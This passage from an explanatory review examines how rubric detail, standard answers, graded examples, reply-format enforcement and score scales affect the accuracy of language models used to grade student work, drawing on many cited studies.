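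Weighted criteria increased the error on the essays for every judge, and the rewritten rubric made little difference for most of them. On the biology answers, checking items separately helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. There were just 48 answers, so the difference is convincing only for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

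The study recommends including the whole rubric by default, and the essay results support that. The headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, doesn't support it, because it compares the study's judges with weaker models that also received the whole rubric. It therefore measures the advantage of a better model. Every design included some kind of rubric, so the study can't show how a judge would have graded without one.

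### Finer score levels

A more detailed rubric often has more levels, and each extra level gives the judge another distinction to get right. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B label short answers to science questions, with a standard answer and guidelines in the prompt. Its accuracy was 76% with two labels (correct and incorrect) and 57% with five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

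Accuracy nearly always falls when there are more options. Based on the published figures, chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement with two labels and 35% with five. The judge was therefore about 25 points above chance with two labels and 22 with five, a smaller drop than the fall in accuracy.

The five labels also don't form a scale, because they include categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", and the judge often called irrelevant answers partially correct. These results therefore don't show that a scale from 0 to 5 is worse than one from 0 to 2. A scale with only "correct" and "incorrect" would have no mark that fits the pupil's half-right answer in the ice example.

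### How to use the rubric, and who the judge should be

Two prompts can contain the same rubric but give the judge different directions for using it. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain request to score with the rubric with a prompt organised according to evidence-centred design. In this method, test developers write down what a score will claim about a student, what would count as evidence for that claim, and how the task brings out that evidence. GPT-OSS-120B marked 500 stories from each of three American school grades on a scale from 0 to 4.

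The new prompt kept the criteria and added instructions for applying them. The judge was to expect what a pupil of that grade can do, choose the level that fits best even if some listed features are missing, and not reward length for its own sake. Without graded examples, QWK rose from about 0.63 to 0.68 in grade 6, from 0.64 to 0.73 in grade 7 and from 0.64 to 0.71 in grade 8. Rank correlation rose by only 0.03 to 0.04, so the judge ordered the stories slightly better, and part of the gain in QWK came from using the scale more as people did. The human markers agreed with each other at 0.94 or above.

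Unlike the plain prompt, the new prompt also asked for the evidence and a rationale before the score. Asking for reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a third prompt with the same rubric and a list of reasoning steps did worse than the plain one in every grade. But the third prompt also began by calling the model an expert writing assessor, so the reasoning steps were not the only difference.

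There is much less evidence about such role descriptions. Corsi and colleagues did not test roles, but they cite earlier work in which small changes to the role or the rubric's framing moved scores by a full grade band. Kucia and colleagues used only one role, an expert essay grader. Mehrabi and colleagues got their best agreement with people by giving the judge a professional role, but their texts were not student work.

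A role can also contradict the way people marked the essays. Huynh and colleagues point out that researchers have told models to act as English teachers when grading a collection of essays, although the guidelines for some of those essays said that markers should not be teachers. Information about the students may matter more than the model's role. Kucia and colleagues did not tell the models the writers' age, level or first language, and think this may have led the models to expect the English of an ideal native speaker.

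### Whether the rubric controls the score

A judge may agree with human markers because it applies the rubric, or because the standard it would use without one happens to resemble theirs. Some results suggest that this default standard has a strong influence even when the prompt includes a rubric. In ELLIPSE, when given only the word "grammar", Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar 1.04 points lower than people did. When given a paragraph describing each level, it still marked 0.95 points lower.

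GPT-4o's marks in the study by Huynh and colleagues also varied little with the rubric. It scored the same essays with a holistic and an analytic rubric, which differ on matters such as conventions. When it scored all the criteria together, the tau between the two sets of marks was 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for human markers. Huynh and colleagues see this as a sign of a consistent understanding of essay quality. It could equally mean that GPT-4o's marks didn't reflect the differences between the rubrics enough. The comparison with human markers is also uneven, because different people used each rubric.

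Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for internal representations of the scoring criteria in 25 small open models as they scored answers from a Taiwanese English exam. They took 26 good answers and had another model write versions of each that were worse on a single criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained markers confirmed which criterion was worse in all 104 damaged versions. For each criterion, the researchers then calculated the average difference between a scoring model's internal states for the original and damaged answers. Adding this difference, called a direction, to the model's internal state should make an answer look better on that criterion.

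In the longer writing tasks, most criteria had their own directions, so the models distinguished them to some extent. Huang and colleagues then added directions while the models scored damaged answers. If the criteria worked separately, the grammar direction should have raised the score most when the grammar was damaged. Directions for five of the six criteria raised the score, but the matching direction raised it by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of the matching direction's effect. They conclude that the criteria share one control.

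The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The models gave one overall score, in which strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. A fair human marker might also raise the total by the same amount for better vocabulary as for better grammar. Huang and colleagues mention another possibility, that the models may have learned the halo effect, a human habit of letting a general impression influence the marks for every trait. All 25 were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and most agreed only modestly with human markers. The study also used only one grading prompt, so it can't show how changing the rubric affects scores.

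A more direct test would change one criterion and check which marks change. If the teacher starts to require the word "density", answers that explain floating correctly without that word should lose a mark, and the rest should keep theirs. A judge that gave every answer the same mark as before would not be following the new rubric, even if it had agreed closely with the teacher under the old one.

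### Choosing between a long rubric and a short one

The main argument for a detailed rubric is that people can see and question the standard. Xiong and colleagues argue that a judge without a clear definition has to infer what the score measures, and may then reward features unrelated to the skill being tested. If the judge also quotes its evidence, a reviewer can check each mark against the rubric. This matters most when students can appeal, because the reviewer needs to know which criteria the model was supposed to apply, although a detailed rubric can't guarantee that the model applied them.

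A rubric also needs detail when the model could not guess the criteria, as with a points scheme or a standard specific to one course. Without that detail, even the most capable model would give wrong marks. For a familiar kind of essay with one overall mark, Yoshida's results suggest that a line or two for each level is usually enough.

The case for a short rubric is strongest with small models and with prompts that ask for several trait marks at once. Some small models failed to follow long instructions or produced no usable score, and sending one criterion at a time sometimes helped. Cost is a weaker reason to shorten the rubric. The full TOEFL rubric made Claude's prompt about 410 tokens longer per essay than the summary did, or five million tokens over the whole collection, but Dev and colleagues estimate that a model grading with a full rubric still costs less than a thousandth of what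 non-expert human markers do.

A school that publishes a detailed rubric but sends the model only a summary saves tokens but weakens its position in an appeal, because the model never received the published criteria. Sending the full rubric avoids that problem but may change how severely the model marks, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The school would then need to compare the new marks with a sample marked by people before using them, even if the new wording only clarified the old criteria.

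## Adding a standard answer or graded examples

A rubric lists what earns marks, a standard answer shows one way to earn full marks, and graded examples show the marks that particular answers received. A teacher can put all three into one prompt, and the judge has to work out something different with each.

| Aid | In the ice example | What the judge still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric (points scheme) | One point for "lighter than water", one for density or equal volumes | Whether the pupil's words express each idea |
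| Standard answer | Ice is less dense than liquid water | Which parts are essential, and which other answers are just as good |
| Graded example | "Ice weighs less than water": 1 out of 2 | Why it earned 1, and what a different answer should earn |

### Comparing answers and counting ideas

Suppose another pupil writes "Un litro de hielo pesa menos que un litro de agua" (a litre of ice weighs less than a litre of water). The answer is complete, because being less dense means weighing less for the same volume, and it earns 2 under the points scheme. A judge told to compare it with the standard answer could still give it 1 because the word "density" is missing.

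Comparing answers with a standard answer works better with rules about which differences matter. The human markers in *Judging the Judges* (2024) accepted any answer that meant the same as the standard answer and allowed harmless extra detail. They rejected less specific answers, such as "December" for "December 20". Under these rules, the litre answer is correct. The first pupil's "pesa menos" (weighs less) is wrong, because right-or-wrong marking has no half marks.

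*Can GPT-4 Replace Human Examiners?*, by Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues, used two kinds of prompt for German macroeconomics questions. One asked the model to rank five students' answers and allowed it to judge them by how close they were to a sample solution. The other asked for points and turned the sample solution into a points scheme by marking "(1)" after each idea worth a point. But the second prompt also described the sample solution as complete, so a correct idea that its author hadn't thought of might earn nothing.

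Experts can disagree about which parts of a standard answer are essential when the answer doesn't mark them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three Thai bar examiners the same standard answers and the same official marking regulation. Two examiners gave 6 to 8 out of 10 to answers that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law, while the third gave them 1 or 2. The standard answer included that section, but neither the standard answer nor the regulation set a penalty for omitting it. Of 26 judge models, 22 scored these answers in or near the range of the two generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one.

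### Prompts with and without a standard answer

Researchers have given judge models solutions since at least 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of questions for testing chatbots. Its standard procedure includes showing the judge GPT-4's solutions to the mathematics and reasoning questions.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such solutions help. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with standard answers, and the researchers added 40 questions from MT-Bench. Experts then marked 1,200 answers by language models as correct or incorrect. Five judge models marked the same answers with no standard answer, with one the judge had written itself, or with one written by a person. The table gives their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), separately for the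 questions each judge had itself answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Right itself: no standard answer | Right itself: human-written | Wrong itself: no standard answer | Wrong itself: judge's own | Wrong itself: human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
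| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Human-written answers helped every judge, most of all on questions that the judge could not answer itself. Without them, agreement on those questions was close to chance. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.81 on questions it had got wrong and 0.59 on questions it had got right. This doesn't show that it graded the first group better, because kappa depends on the share of correct answers, which probably differs between the two groups.

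Current models can answer far more questions than these five, so they should need less help with the facts, but a standard answer can also change how strictly a judge marks. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 570 students' programming exams, each with two human marks out of 35. With the full prompt, Google's Flash-Lite marked 1.78 points too low on average. With the standard solution removed and the rubric kept, it marked 3.30 points too high. The average mark rose by about five points, although the typical error grew by only 0.8. Removing the marking guidelines or the breakdown of points changed the error by at most 0.12.

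For another judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the solution reduced the error from 7.49 points to 4.37. Nearly all of the original error came from marking too low, so its marks must have risen too. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that it had followed the solution too closely, which is a particular risk when grading programs because many different ones can be correct. On a second exam, removing the solution barely changed its error.

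Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found similar generosity in three languages when judges marked model outputs. Adding a standard answer reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgement.

A standard answer can also make judges agree more. In the Thai study, agreement among three leading models was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.47 without the standard answer and to 0.57 without the regulation. These figures come from only 15 answers, and they measure how consistent the judges were with each other, not whether their grades were valid.

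#### Adding criteria to the standard answer

Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Grade Like a Human*, started with a standard answer and added marking criteria. They used six questions from an operating systems course, with 40 student answers to each. The criteria, written by teaching assistants, reduced the average error on four questions, made no difference on one and increased it on another. Added criteria also increased the error on five of six simpler computer science questions.

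Xie and colleagues conclude that detailed criteria improve grading on complex questions but worsen it on simple ones. But a language model wrote the criteria for the simple questions, so the quality of those criteria may be the real cause. On one of those questions, the correlation with human marks fell from 0.69 to 0.03, which looks more like the result of faulty criteria than of too much detail.

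### Wrong, incomplete and machine-written answers

A standard answer is useful only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4 solutions from MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. They also tested deliberately wrong answers, which they made by editing the human-written ones. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement with experts was as follows:

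| Standard answer in the prompt | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

An irrelevant standard answer did no harm, but a wrong one was much worse than none, mainly because judges then marked correct responses wrong. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check machine-written answers instead of writing their own, but checking is enough only when the machine's answer is right. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, so someone would still have to correct its answers to nearly a third of them. Those are also the questions where GPT-4o, as a judge, most needs a correct standard answer.

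Judges do not always follow the standard answer they receive. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct standard answers with false ones and told 13 judges to mark against whatever answer the prompt contained. Half of the answers to be marked matched the false standard answer. On science questions with randomly chosen false answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by marking every answer wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Stronger instructions to follow the standard answer helped GPT-4o but did not solve the problem. Judges were least likely to follow a false standard answer when it contradicted a stable, well-known fact.

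The two studies count opposite behaviours as errors. Krumdick and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the truth, so a judge that overruled a wrong standard answer did well. Lee and colleagues compared them with the answer in the prompt, so the same judge did badly. A teacher would want the judge to overrule a slip in the answer key, but not to fail pupils for leaving out plasma when the class has learned that matter has three states.

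Incomplete standard answers are a more ordinary problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared verdicts based on standard answers with human judgements of 624 model answers, and found that 66 verdicts were too strict and only five were too lenient. Most of the overly strict verdicts occurred where the list of accepted answers was incomplete. A match with the standard answer is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

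If the prompt already has a good rubric, a machine-written solution may add little. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) removed such solutions from the input of short-answer scoring systems built on two small Llama models. Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each possible mark equal weight, changed by only 0.1 points on average.

### Questions with more than one good answer

Standard answers help most when a question has a single correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on factual questions and on summaries of articles, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. On the questions, a judge scored 0.919 with a standard answer and 0.645 with no supporting material. On the summaries, it scored 0.552 with a standard summary and 0.565 without one. Two good summaries can include different facts from an article, and the standard summary led the judge to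 treat correct sentences as errors.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the small judge model Kev-4B reached 88% accuracy with standard answers on JudgeBench, a test set for judges. But when it judged whether answers followed precise instructions, its accuracy was 28% with a standard answer and 50% with a checklist. Even within JudgeBench, it did worst on programming, where two correct programs can look different.

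These results come from model outputs, but the same problem arises with student essays. If a literature question allows several interpretations, a single sample essay could make the other interpretations look wrong. A checklist of what any good essay must do avoids this.

### What graded examples add

A graded example can show the judge how strictly to grade. If the prompt shows that "ice weighs less than water" earned 1, the judge doesn't have to decide whether a half-right answer is worth 0 or 1. In the operating systems study, adding one example with an explanation of its mark reduced the average error on all six questions. On the first five, the correlation with human marks also rose, by between 0.04 and 0.13. On the last question, the error fell from 11.00 to 7.95 points but the correlation stayed at 0.22, so the example there brought the marks closer to the human ones without helping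 the judge rank the answers.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports a similar benefit for school essays. Removing three graded examples from the prompt lowered QWK on one set of essays from 0.663 to 0.503.

Adding a rubric to graded examples can make grading better or worse. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), six models marked work from a bioinformatics course too strictly with only a rubric and too generously with only graded examples. They did best with both. In *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026), however, adding a detailed description of the official criteria to the examples lowered QWK from 0.566 to 0.485 on essays from IELTS, an English exam. This may be because a model can infer the criteria for a familiar kind of essay but not for a particular bioinformatics question.

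#### Choosing the examples

More examples do not always help. In Ghazawi and Simpson's study, 18 examples per question lowered GPT-4's agreement with the course director on seven of 12 Arabic questions. Examples also lengthen the prompt. On the second exam in Habibullah and colleagues' study, some prompts with examples were too long for Flash-Lite to handle.

The choice of sample answers also matters. Xie and colleagues compared random samples of student answers with samples chosen to reflect the spread of marks in the class. They used the samples to improve the rubric, not as examples in the grading prompt. The representative samples gave a lower error on all six questions, though the difference on one was only 0.02 points. *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) instead picks examples that resemble the answer to be graded. Its prompt tells the judge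 to use them only to understand how marking works, not for direct comparison. Without that instruction, a judge might copy the mark of the most similar example and overlook an important difference between the two answers.

The order of the examples could also influence the judge. A list that runs from the lowest mark to the highest ends with a full-mark answer, and the judge might give marks closer to the last one in the list. A teacher can check for this by reversing the list.

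The judge also picks up the severity of whoever marked the examples. Habibullah and colleagues used examples marked by their best AI grader instead of by humans, so any bias in that grader could pass to the next one. Their test group also included the students who had written the examples, so the prompt already contained those students' answers with marks attached. This hardly matters with five students out of 570, but in a class of 30 it could make a prompt look much better than it is.

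### The language of the standard answer

The language comparisons described so far changed the standard answer's language together with other parts of the prompt, so they can't isolate its effect.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives its judge a standard answer in the language of the response, an English version as a cross-check and a list of accepted English names. This could help when a name is spelled differently across languages, but the study does not measure its effect.

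Keeping the standard answer in the student's language at least avoids translation errors and preserves the terms taught in class, which matters if the mark depends on a particular word. For example, a judge can match "menos denso" in a Spanish standard answer directly with a student's answer, but with an English standard answer it would first have to determine whether the student's Spanish means "less dense".

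## Getting the model to return only a score

The Spanish request in the ice example ends with "Escribe solo la nota" (write only the mark). This instruction matters little when a teacher reads every reply, but a school with hundreds of scripts needs it because a program usually collects the marks and has to find one allowed number in each reply. Format compliance is the share of replies that have the requested form and contain an allowed score.

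Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* that compliance is separate from accuracy. If the pupil's half-right answer deserves a 1, the reply "2" is well formed but wrong, while "Merece un punto" (it deserves one point) is right but contains no digit for a program to find. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), ChatGPT gave all 1,783 student essays a valid score from 1 to 6, but its average was 1.90, while the two human raters averaged 4.26 and 4.27.

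### How replies fail

The simplest program for collecting scores takes the first number in the reply. The table shows what this program would record if the judge gave the pupil's answer a 1 or no mark.

| Failure | Possible reply | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | On a scale from 0 to 2, this earns 1 | 0 |
| Several scores | Accuracy 2, completeness 0, overall 1 | 2 |
| Score range | 1 to 2 | 1 |
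| Wrong scale | 5 out of 10 | 5, which is not allowed |
| Score in words | One point | Nothing |
| Refusal | I cannot grade this without a rubric | Nothing |
| Reply cut off | The pupil correctly notes that | Nothing |

An empty result is a safer failure because the program can flag it. In the first two rows, the program records a mark that is allowed but wrong, so nobody has a reason to check it.

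Replies without a usable score are often rare. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), each judge failed to give a usable score in fewer than 3% of its replies, and more than half of those failures were scores written in words or replies cut off before the score. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges scored feedback that small language models wrote for dental hygiene students. Most criteria allowed only scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One judge, Qwen3.8-27B, left out only 0.6% of its scores, but 8.0% fell between the allowed values. Rounding those to the nearest allowed value never changed an average by more than 0.015, though it could matter for a student near the pass mark.

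### Remedies

#### Clearer wording

A teacher can list the allowed marks and forbid anything else. This helps but doesn't always work. In the Arabic wording trials, GPT-4 still sometimes put the mark in a sentence. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) studied multiple-choice tests about images. In one test, Pixtral-12B was told to answer directly with the letter of its chosen option, but it gave no letter for 489 of 1,670 questions. It once replied "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." Allowing replies four times as long lowered the failure rate only from 29% to 27%, so the length limit didn't cause most of the failures.

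The symbols that the prompt asks for can also affect how often a model gives an invalid reply. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) had models judge claims against evidence and answer with either codes or labels. On one dataset, 14.0% of Llama's results included an invalid reply when the prompt asked for codes, compared with 8.2% when it asked for labels. On another, the rate was lower with codes (2.4%) than with labels (14.9%). Qwen's rate never exceeded 0.2%.

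#### Pattern matching

A program can search the model's reply for a fixed pattern, such as "Nota:" followed by 0, 1 or 2. *Inside the Unfair Judge* used a rule of this kind that accepted only a whole number from 1 to 10 in the expected place and counted a reply with several numbers and no clear label as a failure.

Looser rules for extracting answers can change the results. Some of the programs that Hasan and Lwowski examined kept the first matching letter in a reply and others kept the last, which changed one reasoning model's accuracy by 9.5 points. Programs that guess the answer are worse. A model that was asked whether an industrial part was defective replied "The object is a nail", and one program chose the option with the most similar spelling, "Yes", and marked the reply correct.

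That guessing rule gave Pixtral an accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. People checked 110 unreadable replies from Pixtral and a Llama model. The models had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but the guessing rule marked 72% of them as correct. Counting them all as wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% contained the right answer in words. A grading program should therefore pass unreadable replies to a person instead of inventing a mark.

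#### Retries

The program can also send the prompt again. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) did so while raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, until the model gave a score in the allowed range. Fewer than 1% of replies were invalid for most prompts, so the retries hardly affected the results. DeShong and colleagues kept the temperature at 0, and the same scores were missing when they reran the prompts.

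Retrying at a higher temperature is a problem if failures are common, because the answers that needed several attempts get more random marks than the rest, and these may be the hardest answers to grade. A person or a second model can avoid this by reading the mark in the first reply, if it contains one.

#### Required data schemas

A schema specifies the fields a reply must contain and the values each may have, such as a field called "nota" with a whole number from 0 to 2. The reply usually comes as JSON, a text format that programs can read reliably. The prompt can describe the schema, or the company that runs the model can enforce it.

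*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared the two approaches with three models on 115 items. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The accuracy of the values in the replies changed little. Across the 21 models in the main test, more than 84% of replies were valid, but no model got more than 80.4% of the values right.

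A reply can follow the basic format and still contain no score. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) had eight models judge code comments, with the prompts and field names translated into the language of the comments. When one of them, Qwen3-VL-235B, had to reason step by step, more than 60% of its Polish replies and more than 80% of its Dutch ones were valid JSON with empty fields. The schema has to require a score, and the program still has to check that the reply contains one.

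#### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding limits what the model can write as it writes. A model produces one token at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026) explains that, before each choice, the software blocks every token that would break the required format. In the ice example, the first token could only be 0, 1 or 2, and the reply would then have to end.

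Suppose the model has a 90% chance of starting its reply with "The", 5% with "1", 4% with "2" and 1% with "0". Blocking "The" and rescaling the rest gives a 50% chance of a 1, 40% of a 2 and 10% of a 0. The software can now always read the reply, but the mark comes from options that originally had a combined chance of only 10%. If "The" would have begun a refusal, the software has turned that refusal into a mark. Adding an allowed reply such as "cannot grade" would let the model decline to give a mark.

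Scores with more than one digit need extra care because they can span several tokens. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the judge scored from 0 to 100 and wrote its scores one digit at a time, so a program that read only the first token would have recorded an 85 as an 8. Constraining the whole reply prevented this error, but the judge then gave only round numbers.

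Constraining a model's output doesn't necessarily make its answers less accurate. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) let six Qwen models reason freely about a letter puzzle and constrained only the final answer. With JSON answers, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.7 points, but for most of the models this gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Preventing the model from reasoning at all may affect the grade in other ways. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that small models still made content errors after constraints had removed their formatting errors.

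### When the hard answers drop out

Discarding unreadable replies can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose 100 pupils explain why ice floats, and an expert gives 40 of them a 0, 20 a 1 and 40 a 2. The judge agrees with the expert on 36 of the 0s, 10 of the 1s and 36 of the 2s, and is one point off on the rest. Of its 10 errors on the 1s, five are too high and five are too low.

The judge returns only a number for clear answers, but it explains the mark for 16 of the 20 half-right ones, with replies such as "One point, because the pupil does not mention volume". The program can't read those 16 marks, 8 of which match the expert's.

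| Treatment of the 16 replies | Answers counted | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the marks | 100 | 82% | 0.89 |
| The program discards them | 84 | 88% | 0.94 |
| The program counts them as disagreements | 100 | 74% | Not defined |

Discarding the replies raises both measures, though the judge has not graded any answer better. QWK rises partly because most of the borderline answers are gone, so the remaining marks are more spread out. If another prompt produced the same 100 judgements in readable form, its 82% would look worse than 88%, and a teacher might choose the prompt that leaves 16 pupils without a mark.

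In practice, scores are often lost unevenly in this way. Missing scores in the study by DeShong and colleagues clustered in particular judges and criteria, and for one judge in longer prompts. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, a second model re-scored multiple-choice replies that the program could not read, and most of the recovered answers were wrong, so discarding those replies would have made the tested models look more accurate. By contrast, failures in *Inside the Unfair Judge* were about equally common for original and altered texts, so they could hardly distort the comparison between the two.

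Counting a missing score as zero would be unfair to a pupil, and it can also distort comparisons between models. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, describe a test in which 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts failed at its highest reasoning setting. That setting scored below the next one down when failures were counted as zeros, but above it when they were treated as missing. Their method also adjusts for the difficulty of the questions that remain, which discarding the failures would not do.

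#### Reporting the losses

Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting the share of non-compliant replies and the results under at least two scoring rules. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (2024) had already calculated accuracy both as a share of valid answers and as a share of all questions. For the example above, a report would give 84% compliance, 88% agreement on the readable replies, and a possible range for all 100 replies from 74%, if the missing marks were all wrong, to 90%, if they were all right.

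It should also state how many scores came from retries or rounding, and how many replies were lost at each expert mark, which would show that the half-right answers had dropped out. It should give results separately for each language. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 98.49% of its outputs were valid and gives rates for each model and prompt, but it combines English and Chinese, so a problem in one language could go unnoticed.

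### Compliance by language and model

*Enhancing LLM Evaluations* predicted that enforced formats would make unreadable replies a minor problem. They are now a minor problem for some models, but not in every language. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) had 21 judges rate texts that language models had rewritten in a given style. The table shows the percentage of ratings with no usable score, including refusals and replies cut off too early.

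| Judge | English | French | Greek | Bengali | Slovenian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 11 | 47 | 80 | 28 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2 | 3 | 28 | 10 | 4 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A check using only English texts would have missed nearly all of these failures. Claude Opus 4.8 had no failures in four of the six languages but lost about one rating in seven in Swahili. The columns show the language of the rated texts, so we can't tell from them whether changing the language of the instructions would help.

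Mistral 7B followed the reply format almost perfectly, but its ratings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing between them by compliance alone would therefore favour the worse judge.

### The allowed scores

The scale is also part of the reply format, and a judge may not adapt to it. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 4.6% of the scores from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were below 3 on a scale from 3 to 7. Scores within the scale can also depend on its limits.

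Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested 13 scales and 17 judges. All the answers came from language models, not students. Their prompt asks for an evaluation of correctness, completeness and quality, and then for a single number between a minimum and a maximum, with no explanation. In the main experiments, GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and also scored them. The researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100:

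converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

They then counted how often an answer's converted score differed by more than 10 points from its score on the 0 to 5 scale. This happened in 14.2% of comparisons across the other 12 scales, and in 24.0% on the worst scale, which ran from 0.74 to 1.48.

#### The judge's favourite numbers

Further tests showed why some score ranges caused problems. Disagreement in the table is the share of answers whose converted score differed by more than 10 points from the score on a 0 to 100 scale, averaged over six sets of tasks.

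| Scale | Most frequent score | Share of answers | Converted | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |

GPT-5-mini seems to have treated 7.0 as a natural top mark even when the maximum was 7.2. A score of 7.0 on that scale lost 20 points in the conversion. An odd maximum did little harm when the judge used it, as on the scale ending at 2.04. The figure for the scale from 3.7 to 4.7 is less certain because a score of 4.6 converts to exactly 10 points below full marks, which is right at the threshold.

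Naming the maximum reduced the instability. One version of the prompt reserved the maximum for a perfect answer and the minimum for a completely wrong one, with values in between for partly correct answers. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, this cut disagreement with the 0 to 5 scale from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems and from 93.7% to 28.6% on programming, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult user requests. Listing every allowed value helped less and left disagreement at 25.4% on mathematics, 81.1% on programming and 93.7% on Arena-Hard. The first version is in effect a very short rubric, so the gain may come from explaining what the scores mean as well as from naming a number.

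#### Rankings and marks

Changing the scale affected some judges much more than others. When Kim and colleagues compared the 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48 scales on science and mathematics questions, the converted score moved by more than 10 points for 5.3% of answers with Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% with GPT-5.4 and 94.0% with Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones on the 0 to 5 scale. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, it would score the correct one higher about 89% of the time, counting ties as half.

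When GPT-5-mini scored eight models on two sets of tasks, the models ranked in the same order on all six scales tested. The effect therefore matters more to a school with a fixed pass mark than to someone choosing the best model.

#### Instructions in Korean

Kim and colleagues also translated the judge's instructions into Korean but kept the answers in English. Disagreement between scales rose in 64 of 72 combinations of scale and task set, usually by a few points. The table gives the percentages for Arena-Hard and for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

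| Scale compared with 0 to 5 | Arena-Hard, English | Arena-Hard, Korean | LiveCodeBench, English | LiveCodeBench, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| 0 to 100 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 28.8 | 53.8 | 19.4 | 47.4 |

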